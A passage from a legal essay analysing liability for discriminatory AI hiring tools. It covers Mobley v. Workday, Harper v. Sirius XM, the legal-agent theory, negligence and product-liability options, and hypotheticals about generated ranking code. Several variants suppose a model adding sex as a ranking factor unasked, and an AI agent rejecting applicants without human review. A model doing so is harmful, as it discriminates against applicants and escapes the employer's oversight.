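*Harper v. Sirius XM Radio* could produce a ruling on that question. Arshon Harper says he applied for about 150 jobs at the broadcaster and that it rejected him for all but one, according to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Bias* (2025). He sued in federal court in Michigan in August 2025, claiming both disparate impact and intentional discrimination. According to Fisher Phillips' *Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, Harper alleges that Sirius XM's screening software, iCIMS, relied on historical hiring data that carried past bias forward. The software allegedly scored applicants on their schools, zip codes and work histories, which can act as proxies for race. Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) notes that Harper sued the employer, not the vendor, and concludes that employers cannot escape Title VII by outsourcing the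 technology.

The court has not yet endorsed that conclusion. On 6 January 2026 Sirius XM asked for judgment on the pleadings, which would end the case before anyone gathers evidence. The two sides finished their written arguments on 12 March, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. On 17 August Metz Lewis described the case as still pending, with no factual findings. Harper filed the suit without a lawyer but has since hired two, including Roderick Cooks, who also represents Mobley. They submitted product guides to iCIMS's AI features to oppose the motion. Applicants rarely have better evidence at this stage, and an employer that bought its tool may not know much more about how the tool scores people.

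### Responsible for software it cannot inspect

The main objection to holding employers responsible is that they don't control the whole hiring process. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) argues that discrimination law assumes they do, when the software comes in parts from several companies. One program may extract facts from résumés and another may rank the applicants, while the employer sets the cutoff. The employer often receives only a high-level summary of how the tool works, because vendors treat the details as trade secrets.

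Parts that each look fair alone can also discriminate in combination. For instance, a program that reads résumés might record a year of parental leave as a blank, which is harmless until a ranking program penalizes blanks. Even after someone discovers the disparity, it may be impossible to say which part caused it, because each company sees only its own part. The law requires the employer to correct the result, but the employer cannot change the vendor's software, the vendor cannot change the employer's settings, and nothing obliges them to cooperate. Sharma and Molamohammadi draw on a literature review and an analysis of regulations, without testing any hiring system, so they show how these failures can arise but not how common they are.

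*Norris* suggests that an employer can decline to use a tool it cannot check. That is fair to a large company with lawyers and a choice of vendors, but harder on a small firm if every product it can afford is closed. Holding the employer liable also may not help applicants much if the employer can't fix the tool. Sharma and Molamohammadi do not propose to excuse employers, but they want contracts to settle in advance who repairs what, vendors to disclose how they define fairness, and employers to record the settings they used.

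### What the company can learn from generated code

The objection is much weaker for code that a general-purpose model wrote at an employee's request. The company can read, test and edit the whole function, so it can repair the code it is liable for.

An employer can read the code and catch a rule that gives men ten extra points. But it can only tell whether a penalty for time out of work hurts women by counting how many men and women get through, and a small firm may have too few applicants for the count to mean much.

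Code that trains a predictor is harder to check, because the program calculates the weight of each fact from the company's hiring records. In logistic regression, the method in the three-line example that used experience, test scores and age, someone can print the weights. The formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × experience + *b*₂ × test score + *b*₃ × age

where *p* is the predicted chance that the company would hire the person. Suppose the weight on age, *b*₃, comes out at −0.03. A 55-year-old's odds are then e^(−0.03 × 30) ≈ 0.41 times those of a 25-year-old with the same experience and test score. It takes one more line of code to find this out, provided that someone thinks to look.

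Removing age may not solve the problem, because years of experience can partly reveal it. Other popular methods combine hundreds of small decision trees and have no single weight for age, but the company can still test such a predictor by changing the ages in its records and counting who gets through. It is better placed to do this than the buyer of a hosted tool, because it has the predictor and its training records. If the predictor learned from the company's own hiring history to mark down older people, the company can hardly blame a supplier for that.

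But a model might also write a program that sends each résumé to a hosted AI model for a score, which is a natural choice because fixed rules handle free text badly. The company can read the code that requests the score, but it knows no more about how the hosted model produces it than the buyer of a closed product would. Having the code then gives the company little advantage.

Access to the code also helps only if someone at the employer can understand it, and an employee may have asked a model for the function because nobody in the office could write one. The law does not excuse an employer for that lack of expertise, just as it did not excuse Duke Power for failing to study its tests.

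### The employee who asked, and the freelancer

Federal law mostly shields the employee who typed the request from personal liability. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western states held that individual employees are not liable under Title VII or the age discrimination statute. Both laws define an employer to include its legal agents, which the court read as making the company liable for what its people do, rather than making supervisors personally liable. It reasoned that Congress had exempted small businesses (those with fewer than 15 employees under Title VII and fewer than 20 under the age statute) to spare them the cost of lawsuits, so it could not have meant to expose individual workers to the same cost. Other federal appeals courts have generally agreed.

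An employee's intent can still make the company liable. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about an army reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased manager to fire someone. A recruiter who slips an age rule into a ranking function might similarly make the company liable, even if the manager who rejects the applicants is unaware of the rule. The Court did not decide whether bias from a coworker who is not a supervisor would have the same effect.

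Race discrimination is an exception to the employee's protection. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts, regardless of race. It is not limited to employers, and federal courts allow suits against individuals who personally took part in intentional discrimination. An employee who asks for code that marks down Black applicants could therefore owe damages, without the caps that apply under Title VII. Section 1981 does not cover sex or age discrimination, and an employee who did not know that a factor was a proxy for race would not be liable under it.

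State laws differ on who besides the employer can be liable for employment discrimination. New York forbids any person to aid or abet it, and courts there have applied this to individual employees. California has a similar provision, but its supreme court held in *Reno v. Baird* (1998) that supervisors are not personally liable for discriminatory personnel decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed an aiding-and-abetting claim against Workday under California law in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

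A freelance programmer who has a model write the function for a client usually employs nobody, so they fall outside Title VII's definition of an employer. An applicant could argue that the freelancer was the client's legal agent, but *Miller*'s reasoning about small businesses makes that difficult. Section 1981 applies to freelancers as it does to employees. New York's aiding-and-abetting rule may also cover them, since the state's highest court held in *Griffin v. Sirva* (2017) that it can apply to parties other than the worker's employer. That case involved a national moving company whose contract with a local mover set standards for the criminal records of the local mover's workers. A freelancer has much less power over a client, so an applicant would probably need evidence that the freelancer knew what the code was for. The client remains liable for running the code, but may be able to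 recover some of the cost from the freelancer under their contract.

### The four variants

In variant A, where the employee asks for code that marks down anyone over 50, the company is liable for much the same reason the EEOC gave for suing iTutorGroup. A written policy against discrimination would not excuse the company, and if a jury finds the violation willful, the age statute doubles the back pay. The employee is not personally liable under federal law, though the company may well fire them.

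The view goes furthest beyond settled law in Variant B, where the model adds sex as a factor without being asked, because disparate treatment requires intent and failing to read the code is carelessness. Creel and Rynarzewska think juries may still find intent, and cite a Pew survey in which more than eight in ten American adults were concerned about bias in AI hiring decisions. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), jurors who disbelieve an employer's explanation may infer that it discriminated on purpose. However, general distrust of AI is weak evidence about what one company knew, and jurors might believe a recruiter who has clearly never read Python code. The rejected women would have good reason to bring a disparate-impact claim as well, since it does not require intent.

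The view fits the law on variant C, the penalty for time out of work, as long as the ordinary reading of disparate impact continues to hold. Under that reading, a company can be liable without knowing about the effect on women. But such liability corrects one employer at a time. If the same model suggests the same penalty to a thousand companies, each has to discover the problem from its own applicants, and many will have too few applicants to notice it.

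When an AI agent writes the function, runs it and sends the rejections, as in variant D, the company makes its main decision earlier, when it lets the agent reject people without approval. It could require the agent to save its code and wait for a person to check it. Montgomery warns that such a person may be there mainly to take the blame, since people tend to defer to automated output and a reviewer who can only approve is not much of a check. The agent may also write a new function for the next vacancy, so the company can learn little about this month's code from last month's test. A company that keeps no copy of either function may be unable to explain its rejections, and it can't cite a vendor's trade secrets as the reason.

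## The view that whoever is handed the decision answers for it

Derek Mobley's complaint of 21 February 2023 named only Workday, whose screening software was used by all the companies that had rejected him. He asked to represent other applicants who were Black, over 40 or disabled. The suit rests on the view that a company that takes over part of an employer's hiring is directly responsible for that part. The employer remains liable, but the applicant can also sue a vendor that has handled applications for thousands of employers.

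That can transform the statistics. In the earlier example of a small employer, where 10 of 25 men and 6 of 25 women advanced, *z* was only 1.2. If twenty such employers use the same tool and get the same results, the pooled figures are 200 of 500 men and 120 of 500 women. The impact ratio stays at 0.60, but now

*z* = (0.40 − 0.24) / √(0.32 × 0.68 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 5.4

No employer could have seen this in its own records, and a suit against any one of them would probably fail. A suit against the vendor has a better chance, provided the tool works much the same way for all twenty employers.

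### The July 2024 ruling

In his first complaint, Mobley argued that Workday was an employment agency, and Workday replied that it only supplied software. Judge Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because the facts it alleged did not bring Workday under the statutes on any theory, but she let Mobley amend it. A month later he filed a new version with more detail about his applications, arguing that Workday was an employment agency, a legal agent or an "indirect employer", meaning a company that interferes with a person's access to a job at another company. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him that April.

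The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) accepted the legal-agent theory and rejected the employment-agency one. An employment agency finds workers for employers, but Mobley had found the jobs himself on sites such as LinkedIn and encountered Workday's software only after deciding to apply. He also argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because Ninth Circuit law does not treat knowledge of an effect as intent. It allowed him to revive those claims if he found evidence of intent. The court did not need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

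The legal-agent theory rests on the words "any agent," which appear in Title VII's definition of an employer and in the age and disability statutes. Lin read them to mean that a company doing an employer's traditional work on its behalf must itself obey the ban on discrimination. She relied on decisions by federal appeals courts in other regions, including a 1982 decision from New York, *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance*. An outside administrator had calculated employees' pensions from mortality tables that gave men larger payments, and the court held it liable because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it. The method of calculation made no difference. If software were exempt, Lin wrote, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less.

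She then explained which software falls outside the theory. If an employer uses a spreadsheet program to sort workers by birthdate and filter out everyone over forty, the employer has discriminated. But the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's legal agent, because the program, unlike Workday's software as Mobley described it, takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* calls this the first ruling on whether developers of hiring software can be independently liable for discrimination. At that stage the court had to assume Mobley's allegations were true. Workday denied them in its answer that August.

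### The age collective and HiredScore

In May 2025 Mobley won permission to notify other older applicants about the suit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onward and were "denied employment recommendations". They must opt in to join. The group could be very large, since Workday gave a figure of about 1.1 billion applications for the period. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports this as the number of applications rejected, while Chang reports it as the number processed.

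Workday objected that nobody belonged in this group, because its software does not recommend anyone. One of the features at issue, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills listed in a job posting and in an application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday seemed to argue that this is not a recommendation because the software cannot reject anyone without some involvement by the employer. Lin replied that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically, so Mobley's theory would hold even if Workday were right.

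Workday also pointed out that its customers can leave the AI features off. The court found that the group already included only people whose applications an employer had evaluated with those features (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It also didn't matter at this stage that a feature might affect applicants differently from one employer to another, because Lin was applying a lenient standard, close to asking whether the allegations were plausible. Once the two sides have exchanged evidence, Workday can ask her to break up the group.

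On 29 July 2025 the court extended the group to applicants whom HiredScore had scored, ranked or screened. Workday had acquired HiredScore in 2024 and argued that HiredScore's software was a separate product on a separate platform. The court left the question of different algorithms for later. According to Chang, Workday could exclude a customer only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen candidates. In December 2025 Lin approved a plan for notifying applicants.

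### The rulings of 2026

By then Mobley had asked to add three plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination and new claims under California law. On 6 March 2026 Lin held that the federal age statute protects job applicants. Workday had argued that Congress must have left applicants out, because it had tried and failed to amend the statute to include them. According to HR Dive, Lin answered that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments. She dismissed some of the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up the effect as "not much, carry on". In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling mid-case, because doing so would not advance the litigation.

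A ruling on evidence may hurt the applicants more. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, a magistrate judge declined on 29 May 2026 to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. One reason to sue a vendor is that it may know more about its tool than any customer does, and this ruling lets Workday withhold some of that knowledge.

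The California claims returned in June. Workday argued that the state's civil rights law should not apply, a position Lin called "odd" at a hearing, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. On 22 June she let the claims proceed, including those of plaintiffs who live in other states, because Workday had allegedly designed its tools and run the screening from its California headquarters.

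Lin also held that day that a legal agent answers under California law for its own conduct, and this holding matters more for the division of responsibility. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend on its customers' liability. Lin followed *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the state's supreme court allowed claims against a company that ran medical screenings of job applicants for employers. Mobley's earlier claim that Workday had aided and abetted its customers failed because he had not shown that any particular employer discriminated. The legal-agent theory does not require him to show that.

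Lin also allowed a plaintiff with a history of cancer and asthma to argue that the software used medical leave and patterns of treatment as proxies for disability. The plaintiffs had added a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. Lin struck it out because they did not have permission to add it.

Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control". No court has yet decided whether the tools put anyone at a disadvantage. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment within the next few years. At that stage, a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial.

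### What makes a company a legal agent

In an essay published in the *Stanford Law Review Online* in September 2026, Chang tries to give the theory a legal basis that a skeptical appeals court would accept. Title VII does not define "agent". In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), a case about pension rights, the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a term with a settled common-law meaning and does not define it, courts should presume that Congress intended that meaning.

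Chang takes the common-law meaning from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of the subject. One party must show that it wants the other to act for it. The other must act on its behalf, be subject to its control, and agree to the arrangement, which it can do by performing the work. Three of these requirements are easy to meet in Workday's case, because employers sign a contract and upload job postings, and Workday screens applicants for them.

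The control requirement is difficult because an employer that cannot see a vendor's scoring rules cannot direct them or watch them operate. The vendor could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor, not a legal agent. Chang answers that the law requires a right to control, whether or not anyone exercises it. An employer can switch features off, change their settings, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. Under the *Restatement*, someone can also be a legal agent while exercising professional judgment that the other party has no right to dictate, as a lawyer does for a client. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for the arrangement in which the employer keeps the formal right of control while the software does the screening.

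The answer is plausible, but it makes control very easy to prove. Anyone who buys a spreadsheet program can change its settings or cancel the subscription, so control cannot distinguish Workday from the spreadsheet. The answer also seems hard to reconcile with Lin's reasoning, since one of her grounds for holding Workday separately liable was that its tools were allegedly not under its customers' tight control. The two positions are consistent only if the law requires much less control over a legal agent than over an employee. Chang cites a decision in which a federal appeals court said so, describing the control needed for a legal agent as "minimal". Workday's public statement that its customers have full control would therefore help Mobley prove control, although it weakens his claim that they delegated the decision.

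### How much of the decision the vendor makes

Since control does little to distinguish vendors, Chang's test depends on "decisional weight", the vendor's share of the decision. That share is largest when the vendor's software rejects applicants before anyone at the employer opens their files. A rejection that arrives faster than a person could have read the application is evidence that this happened. A vendor has no share in the decision if it only provides a candidate database that does not score or filter anyone.

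HiredScore is in between, because it makes recommendations that recruiters then review. Chang would look at what the recruiters do with them. Suppose the software gives 300 of 400 applicants a low rating and the company interviews 20 people. If all 20 come from the other 100, in one vacancy after another, a low rating works as a rejection even if the company calls it advice. If eight of the 20 had low ratings, the recruiters are evidently using their own judgment. Chang sets no cutoff between the two. Applicants who don't yet have access to internal records could point to a vendor's advertising about how much screening time its software saves, or to statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

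This test could undermine the certification of Mobley's group. Lin certified the group "regardless of the degree to which particular employers place weight" on the recommendations, because the software's effect on older applicants is a common issue. But if a vendor's status depends on how recruiters behave, Workday could be a legal agent for one customer and only a toolmaker for another that uses the same feature. Workday has good reason to make this argument when it asks Lin to break up the group.

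Chang uses three other situations to show the theory's limits. In one, a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and an employer downloads them and runs the model itself. Because it has delegated nothing to the developer, the employer alone is liable.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, involves software that recommends candidates to recruiters. The plaintiffs, whose lawyers include former EEOC chair Jenny Yang, sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute, which regulate companies that compile reports about people. They made no claim under Title VII. Chang connects this choice to the smaller part that Eightfold's software plays in the decision. The choice is weak evidence for that connection, because lawyers might prefer statutes that do not require proof of discrimination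 anyway.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false accusation against Mark Walters, a radio host. The journalist recognized it as false within about an hour and a half. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. In Chang's reading, OpenAI had taken over none of the journalist's work, because he wrote the prompt and judged the answer himself. The court applied defamation law and did not rule on agency, so the case illustrates Chang's test but is weak authority for it.

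### Workday's objections

Workday relies mainly on *Miller*, which protects individual employees from personal liability under Title VII. Workday reads it broadly, to mean that the words "any agent" make employers liable for what others do on their behalf but never make those others liable themselves. The district court held that Workday had raised this argument too late, and rejected it anyway. Unlike the employees protected in *Miller*, Workday is not an individual with limited resources. The judges in *Miller* also reasoned that suing supervisors is unnecessary because an employer facing liability will keep them in line, but Workday's customers cannot control its algorithms in that way.

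Workday added that if legal agents were covered, Congress would have had no need to mention employment agencies separately. Lin answered that an employment agency finds candidates, while a legal agent does something the employer would otherwise do itself, such as rejecting them.

Chang calls Workday's reading of *Miller* a regional outlier and cites contrary decisions by the appeals courts in New York, Boston and Atlanta. But Workday is being sued in the region that *Miller* governs, and the appeals court there does not have to follow decisions from other regions. That court has not ruled on a company acting as a legal agent, so the theory could still fail on appeal.

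The other objection rests on *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision that ended deference to federal agencies. Workday used it against the ruling on older applicants, and others have extended the argument to the legal-agent theory, which the EEOC had supported. Chang replies convincingly that Lin relied on the words of the statute and on earlier cases rather than on deference. If judges must find the best meaning of "agent" for themselves, *Darden* requires them to look to the common law.

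Chang's argument is weaker where it relies on *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* and *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, two 1998 decisions in which the Supreme Court applied the common law of agency to sexual harassment under Title VII. Both concerned an employer's liability for its supervisors, a use of agency law that Workday accepts. Neither made an agent liable for its own acts. Chang also suggests that the EEOC's 2024 brief is still persuasive, but that depends partly on whether the EEOC has been consistent, and it has since withdrawn related guidance.

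Another practical objection is that liability would cripple companies that sell online software. Chang points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have operated under similar liability for decades. Workday already negotiates contracts with more than ten thousand customers, and it could use them to settle which side pays if an applicant wins.

### California's definition

California's employment regulations have included a version of the theory since October 2025. They define an "agent" as any person acting on an employer's behalf, "directly or indirectly", to exercise "a function traditionally exercised by the employer". The definition applies even when an automated system makes all or part of the decision. The wording Chang quotes does not mention control, so applicants suing under California law may not have to prove it.

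Chang treats the agreement between the regulations, Lin's 2024 order and Mobley's latest complaint as evidence that the theory is sound, on the grounds that three independent drafters wrote them. But the drafters were hardly independent, since California finished its regulations after Lin's order, and Mobley's lawyers had every reason to copy language that had already succeeded in court. The regulations are important instead because they would survive if a federal appeals court rejected the theory under Title VII.

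They could also reach beyond the state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, and Lin's June ruling applied California law to screening that Workday allegedly ran from there, even for applicants who live elsewhere. A developer whose AI agent rejected an applicant in Ohio might also face a claim under California law, if the developer counts as a legal agent at all.

### From Workday to a general-purpose model

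No court has decided whether the developer of a general-purpose model can be an employer's legal agent, so applying the theory to the recruiting office is an inference.

Variant A is nearly identical to the spreadsheet example. The employee chose to mark down people over 50, and the model turned that instruction into Python. The developer probably did not become a legal agent by supplying the program.

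Variants B and C are harder because the model, unlike a spreadsheet, proposed the criterion. The employer here gave no criteria beyond asking for a good ranking, so applicants could quote Lin's remark that Workday's software was not just implementing "the criteria that employers set forth".

Still, Lin thought employers had delegated the function of rejecting applicants or moving them forward, and a model that writes code does neither. In *Spirt* the court held the pension administrator liable for calculating unequal payments. A code-writing model is more like the person who compiled the mortality tables. Chang's test also points to the company, which could have changed or discarded the code before running it. On balance, a hosted model that only writes code looks like the spreadsheet, even when it supplies the formula.

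This conclusion is less secure if nobody reads the code. Chang treats a recommendation that recruiters almost never override as a decision by the vendor. By the same logic, if employees nearly always run the first ranking function the model writes, the model has a large share of the decision, even though they could have edited every line. Chang does not discuss generated code, and a court might rule that a company cannot make its software supplier a legal agent by failing to review the code.

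The answer also changes if the code sends each résumé to a hosted model for a score, because the model then rates individual applicants, much as Candidate Skills Match does. In that case, the developer's responsibility depends on how closely the company follows the ratings.

In variant D, the AI agent ranks the applicants and emails the rejections, much like Workday. It rejects people before anyone at the company has opened their files, which puts it near the top of Chang's scale. If the agent runs on the developer's service, the applicants can argue that the company delegated its screening to the developer.

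The developer would have a defense that Workday lacks. Workday sells recruiting software and knows that its customers use it to hire. The developer offered a general service to an employee who accepted its standard terms, and it may not know that its service is screening applicants for a sales job. Performing a task can count as agreeing to do it, but an offer to carry out whatever a user types is weak evidence that the developer agreed to take on an employer's hiring. The employee may also have lacked the authority to delegate that hiring. The developer could not settle the matter by stating in its terms that it is nobody's legal agent, because courts look past such labels. Terms that forbid using the model to reject applicants would be better evidence that the developer never agreed to the job.

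If the company had downloaded the same model and run the AI agent on its own computers, Chang would not hold the developer liable. Two applicants could therefore receive the same rejection from the same software but have different companies to sue. If a vendor had built a recruiting product on the developer's model, the vendor would be the more obvious legal agent because it took on the screening.

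Even a developer that qualifies as a legal agent would mostly face disparate-impact claims. Under the July 2024 ruling, a developer's knowledge that its AI agents sometimes add sex to a ranking function would not by itself prove intent. To prove it, the rejected women would need evidence that someone at the developer wanted the result.

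## The view that the model developer should share the fault

If liability falls on the employer, or on whoever took over the employer's decision, the developer of a model that only wrote a ranking function mostly avoids it. Under a third view, the employer would remain liable, but the developer would pay part of the damages because the way it trained the model helped produce the rule.

The main argument for this view is that the developer is better placed to prevent the discrimination. An employer sees one function, while the developer can generate ten thousand with its model and count how many use sex or age. Tests by Bui and colleagues suggest that the pattern is regular enough to measure. If the developer changes the training, every employer that uses the hosted model gets the change, whereas an employer that deletes a discriminatory line fixes only its own code.

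Lawyers often explain carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose 5,000 small firms each run one ranking function written by the same model. One function in ten discriminates, and each of those costs the rejected applicants $10,000. The expected harm per firm is 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000, so a firm is not careless if it skips a proper check that costs $2,000. But the expected harm across all the firms is $5 million, and a developer that could prevent half of it for $1 million would be careless not to. The figures are invented, and disparate-impact law does not excuse a firm for having been careful. Still, the example shows why someone might want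 the developer to pay as well, since fixing a mistake can be worthwhile for the developer even when looking for it is not worthwhile for any single firm.

Employers have their own reason to like this view, since a developer that shared the fault might also share the cost of a lawsuit. But Title VII gives an employer no right to make others pay part of what it owes. The Supreme Court held this in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), where an airline that had underpaid its female cabin attendants wanted the unions that had negotiated the pay to cover part of the bill. An employer that loses a Title VII suit over generated code would therefore have to rely on its contract or state law to recover part of the cost from the model developer.

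### Negligence

To win a negligence suit against the model developer, a rejected applicant would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. (A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can claim damages.)

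In variant B, where the model added sex without being asked, the applicant seems able to prove carelessness and causation. She could show that ordinary testing would have revealed the model's tendency to do this, and that she would have reached the top 20 without the line of code that uses sex.

The duty of care is much harder to establish. Everyone has a general duty to take care not to injure people or damage their property, but an applicant who misses out on a sales job loses wages and may suffer distress. Courts call the lost wages pure economic loss, and they recognize a duty to avoid causing such loss or distress only in narrow circumstances. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client, and a lender who relied on the report lost money. New York's highest court denied the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no contract or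 other special relationship with the accountants. Unlike the lender, who had read the report, the applicant never saw anything the model wrote, so her position is even weaker.

Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes" and thinks some of them are indefensible. His examples are an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, a chatbot that sexually traumatizes a child, and a shop's security system that locks in an innocent shopper. In each case the developer may have been careless, yet existing negligence law would probably leave the victim without a remedy. He wants courts to recognize a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them.

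Ramakrishnan defends this duty on several grounds. Many developers have publicly promised governments that they would guard against such behavior. Courts have created torts before when the law lagged behind ordinary morality, as they did for invasion of privacy. The victims depend on the developer's care and cannot protect themselves, and the developer made the AI agent and its bad dispositions. He also finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee. The loss was purely economic, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud.

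It is uncertain whether that duty would cover discrimination, because hiring discrimination is mostly a wrong that legislatures created. The older common law let an employer turn away almost anyone for any reason. As recently as 2019, in *Williams v. Sacramento River Cats*, a California appeals court refused to recognize a common-law claim for refusing to hire someone because of race, even against the baseball club that had rejected the applicant.

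Applicants could answer that a discrimination suit is already a kind of tort suit. In *Curtis v. Loether* (1974), the Supreme Court described a housing discrimination claim in roughly those terms, reasoning that the statute defines a new duty and lets courts compensate people for its breach. On that view, deliberate discrimination belongs on Ramakrishnan's list with fraud. But a legislature that defines a duty also decides who owes it. Title VII does not name software companies, and a judge might well conclude that Congress would have to add them.

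Ramakrishnan's duty would also leave out much of what model developers could prevent. A human programmer who gives men ten extra points has discriminated on purpose, so an explicit rule in variant B fits his test reasonably well, especially if an AI agent also runs the code. But a programmer who deducts points for time out of work because sales contacts go stale has done nothing intentionally wrong. The duty would therefore not cover variant C, even though employers are least likely to notice the problem in that variant.

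He would also make carelessness easier to prove by letting the victim of a clear malfunction take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. It would be a weak defense for a developer to argue that adding sex to a list of inputs is no malfunction because most models do it. A court can find a whole industry careless, as one did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). It held a tugboat owner liable for barges that sank in a storm because the owner's tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

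Some scholars would skip these questions and hold the developer liable for the model's "torts", much as an employer pays for harm caused by a careless employee. Ramakrishnan rejects this, arguing that the company's conduct is what matters. Scanning generated code with a separate program might work better than retraining the model, but if the law judged only the model's conduct, the developer would have some reason to retrain anyway.

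### Product liability and free speech

Product liability is an alternative to proving negligence. Under the usual test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An obvious candidate for the alternative design would be a version of the model that leaves sex out of ranking functions unless the user asks for it.

Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. A federal court in Florida was the first to consider the question for a general-purpose model, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). It allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed, and the companies later agreed to settle. Even if courts treat software as a product, product liability would not cover every model, because it generally requires a commercial sale or distribution and many developers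 release models free for anyone to download.

An applicant would still face the same obstacle as in negligence, because product liability compensates for injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan cites *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises* (2011), in which a New Jersey restaurant served meat to vegetarians. The court held that the restaurant had no duty of care to protect them from emotional distress, and it rejected their product liability claim. If people who ate the product could not recover for distress, an applicant whose name was processed by a function is unlikely to recover for it either.

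Henderson (2025), in *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes*, adds two obstacles. Many statutes and torts require proof of what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for a model's output. Constitutional speech protections may also shield outputs or the models themselves, though legal scholars disagree about how far. The speech argument seems weaker for decision code than for a chatbot's opinions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that code is speech but let the government regulate what the code does when someone runs it.

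### Operational agency

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, 2026) tries to solve the problem of proving intent. It proposes that courts treat three features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it, without making the system itself a defendant. The goal the system pursues is evidence of intent, its capacity to predict consequences is evidence of foresight, and its safeguards show how much care its makers took.

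The court would then draw a graph with a point for each person, company and AI system. Each line between two points represents a contribution to the harm, such as designing a tool or choosing to use it, and counts for more when the evidence of fault is stronger. In one example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other AI agents that copy protected material on a large scale. If the user had no idea this would happen, most of the responsibility falls on the developer. If the user steered the system toward copying, the user's line also counts for more and may cut off the developer's responsibility, although the developer may still be liable for making a tool that is so easy to misuse.

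Those two users correspond quite well to the employee in the two variants of the recruiting office example. In variant A, the employee asked for code that marks down people over 50 and would bear much of the fault. In variant B, the employee asked only for a good ranking, so the court would closely examine whether the developer knew from published tests that models add protected traits, and whether it had trained its model to leave them out.

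Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to SafeRent, the tenant-scoring company. Under its settlement, SafeRent must for five years withhold voucher holders' scores from landlords who use its model for affordable housing. Mukherjee and Chang treat this as strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a settlement is a compromise, and agreeing to withhold a score does not prove that SafeRent could have built a fairer one. Their graph also includes a line for the landlord's fault in choosing a flawed tool.

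On Workday, they argue that software which scores applicants by their resemblance to past successful employees has a discriminatory goal if the past hiring was biased. Judge Lin did not treat knowledge of a discriminatory effect as intent, so she would be unlikely to infer intent from this way of scoring. Their evidence about foresight and safeguards would be more useful in a negligence suit, where the question is whether the company took reasonable care.

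The framework also depends on another law to make the defendant liable. SafeRent and Workday both faced claims under discrimination statutes. If a general-purpose model wrote the function, the graph could help a court divide fault, but the applicant would still need a statute or a tort that allows her to sue the developer.

### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado's 2024 Senate Bill 24-205 would have given developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems a duty of reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, as Labor and Employment Law Insights notes. Negligence law lacks this duty, but only the state's attorney general could have enforced it, and the act never took effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, as "hard-fought" and narrower.

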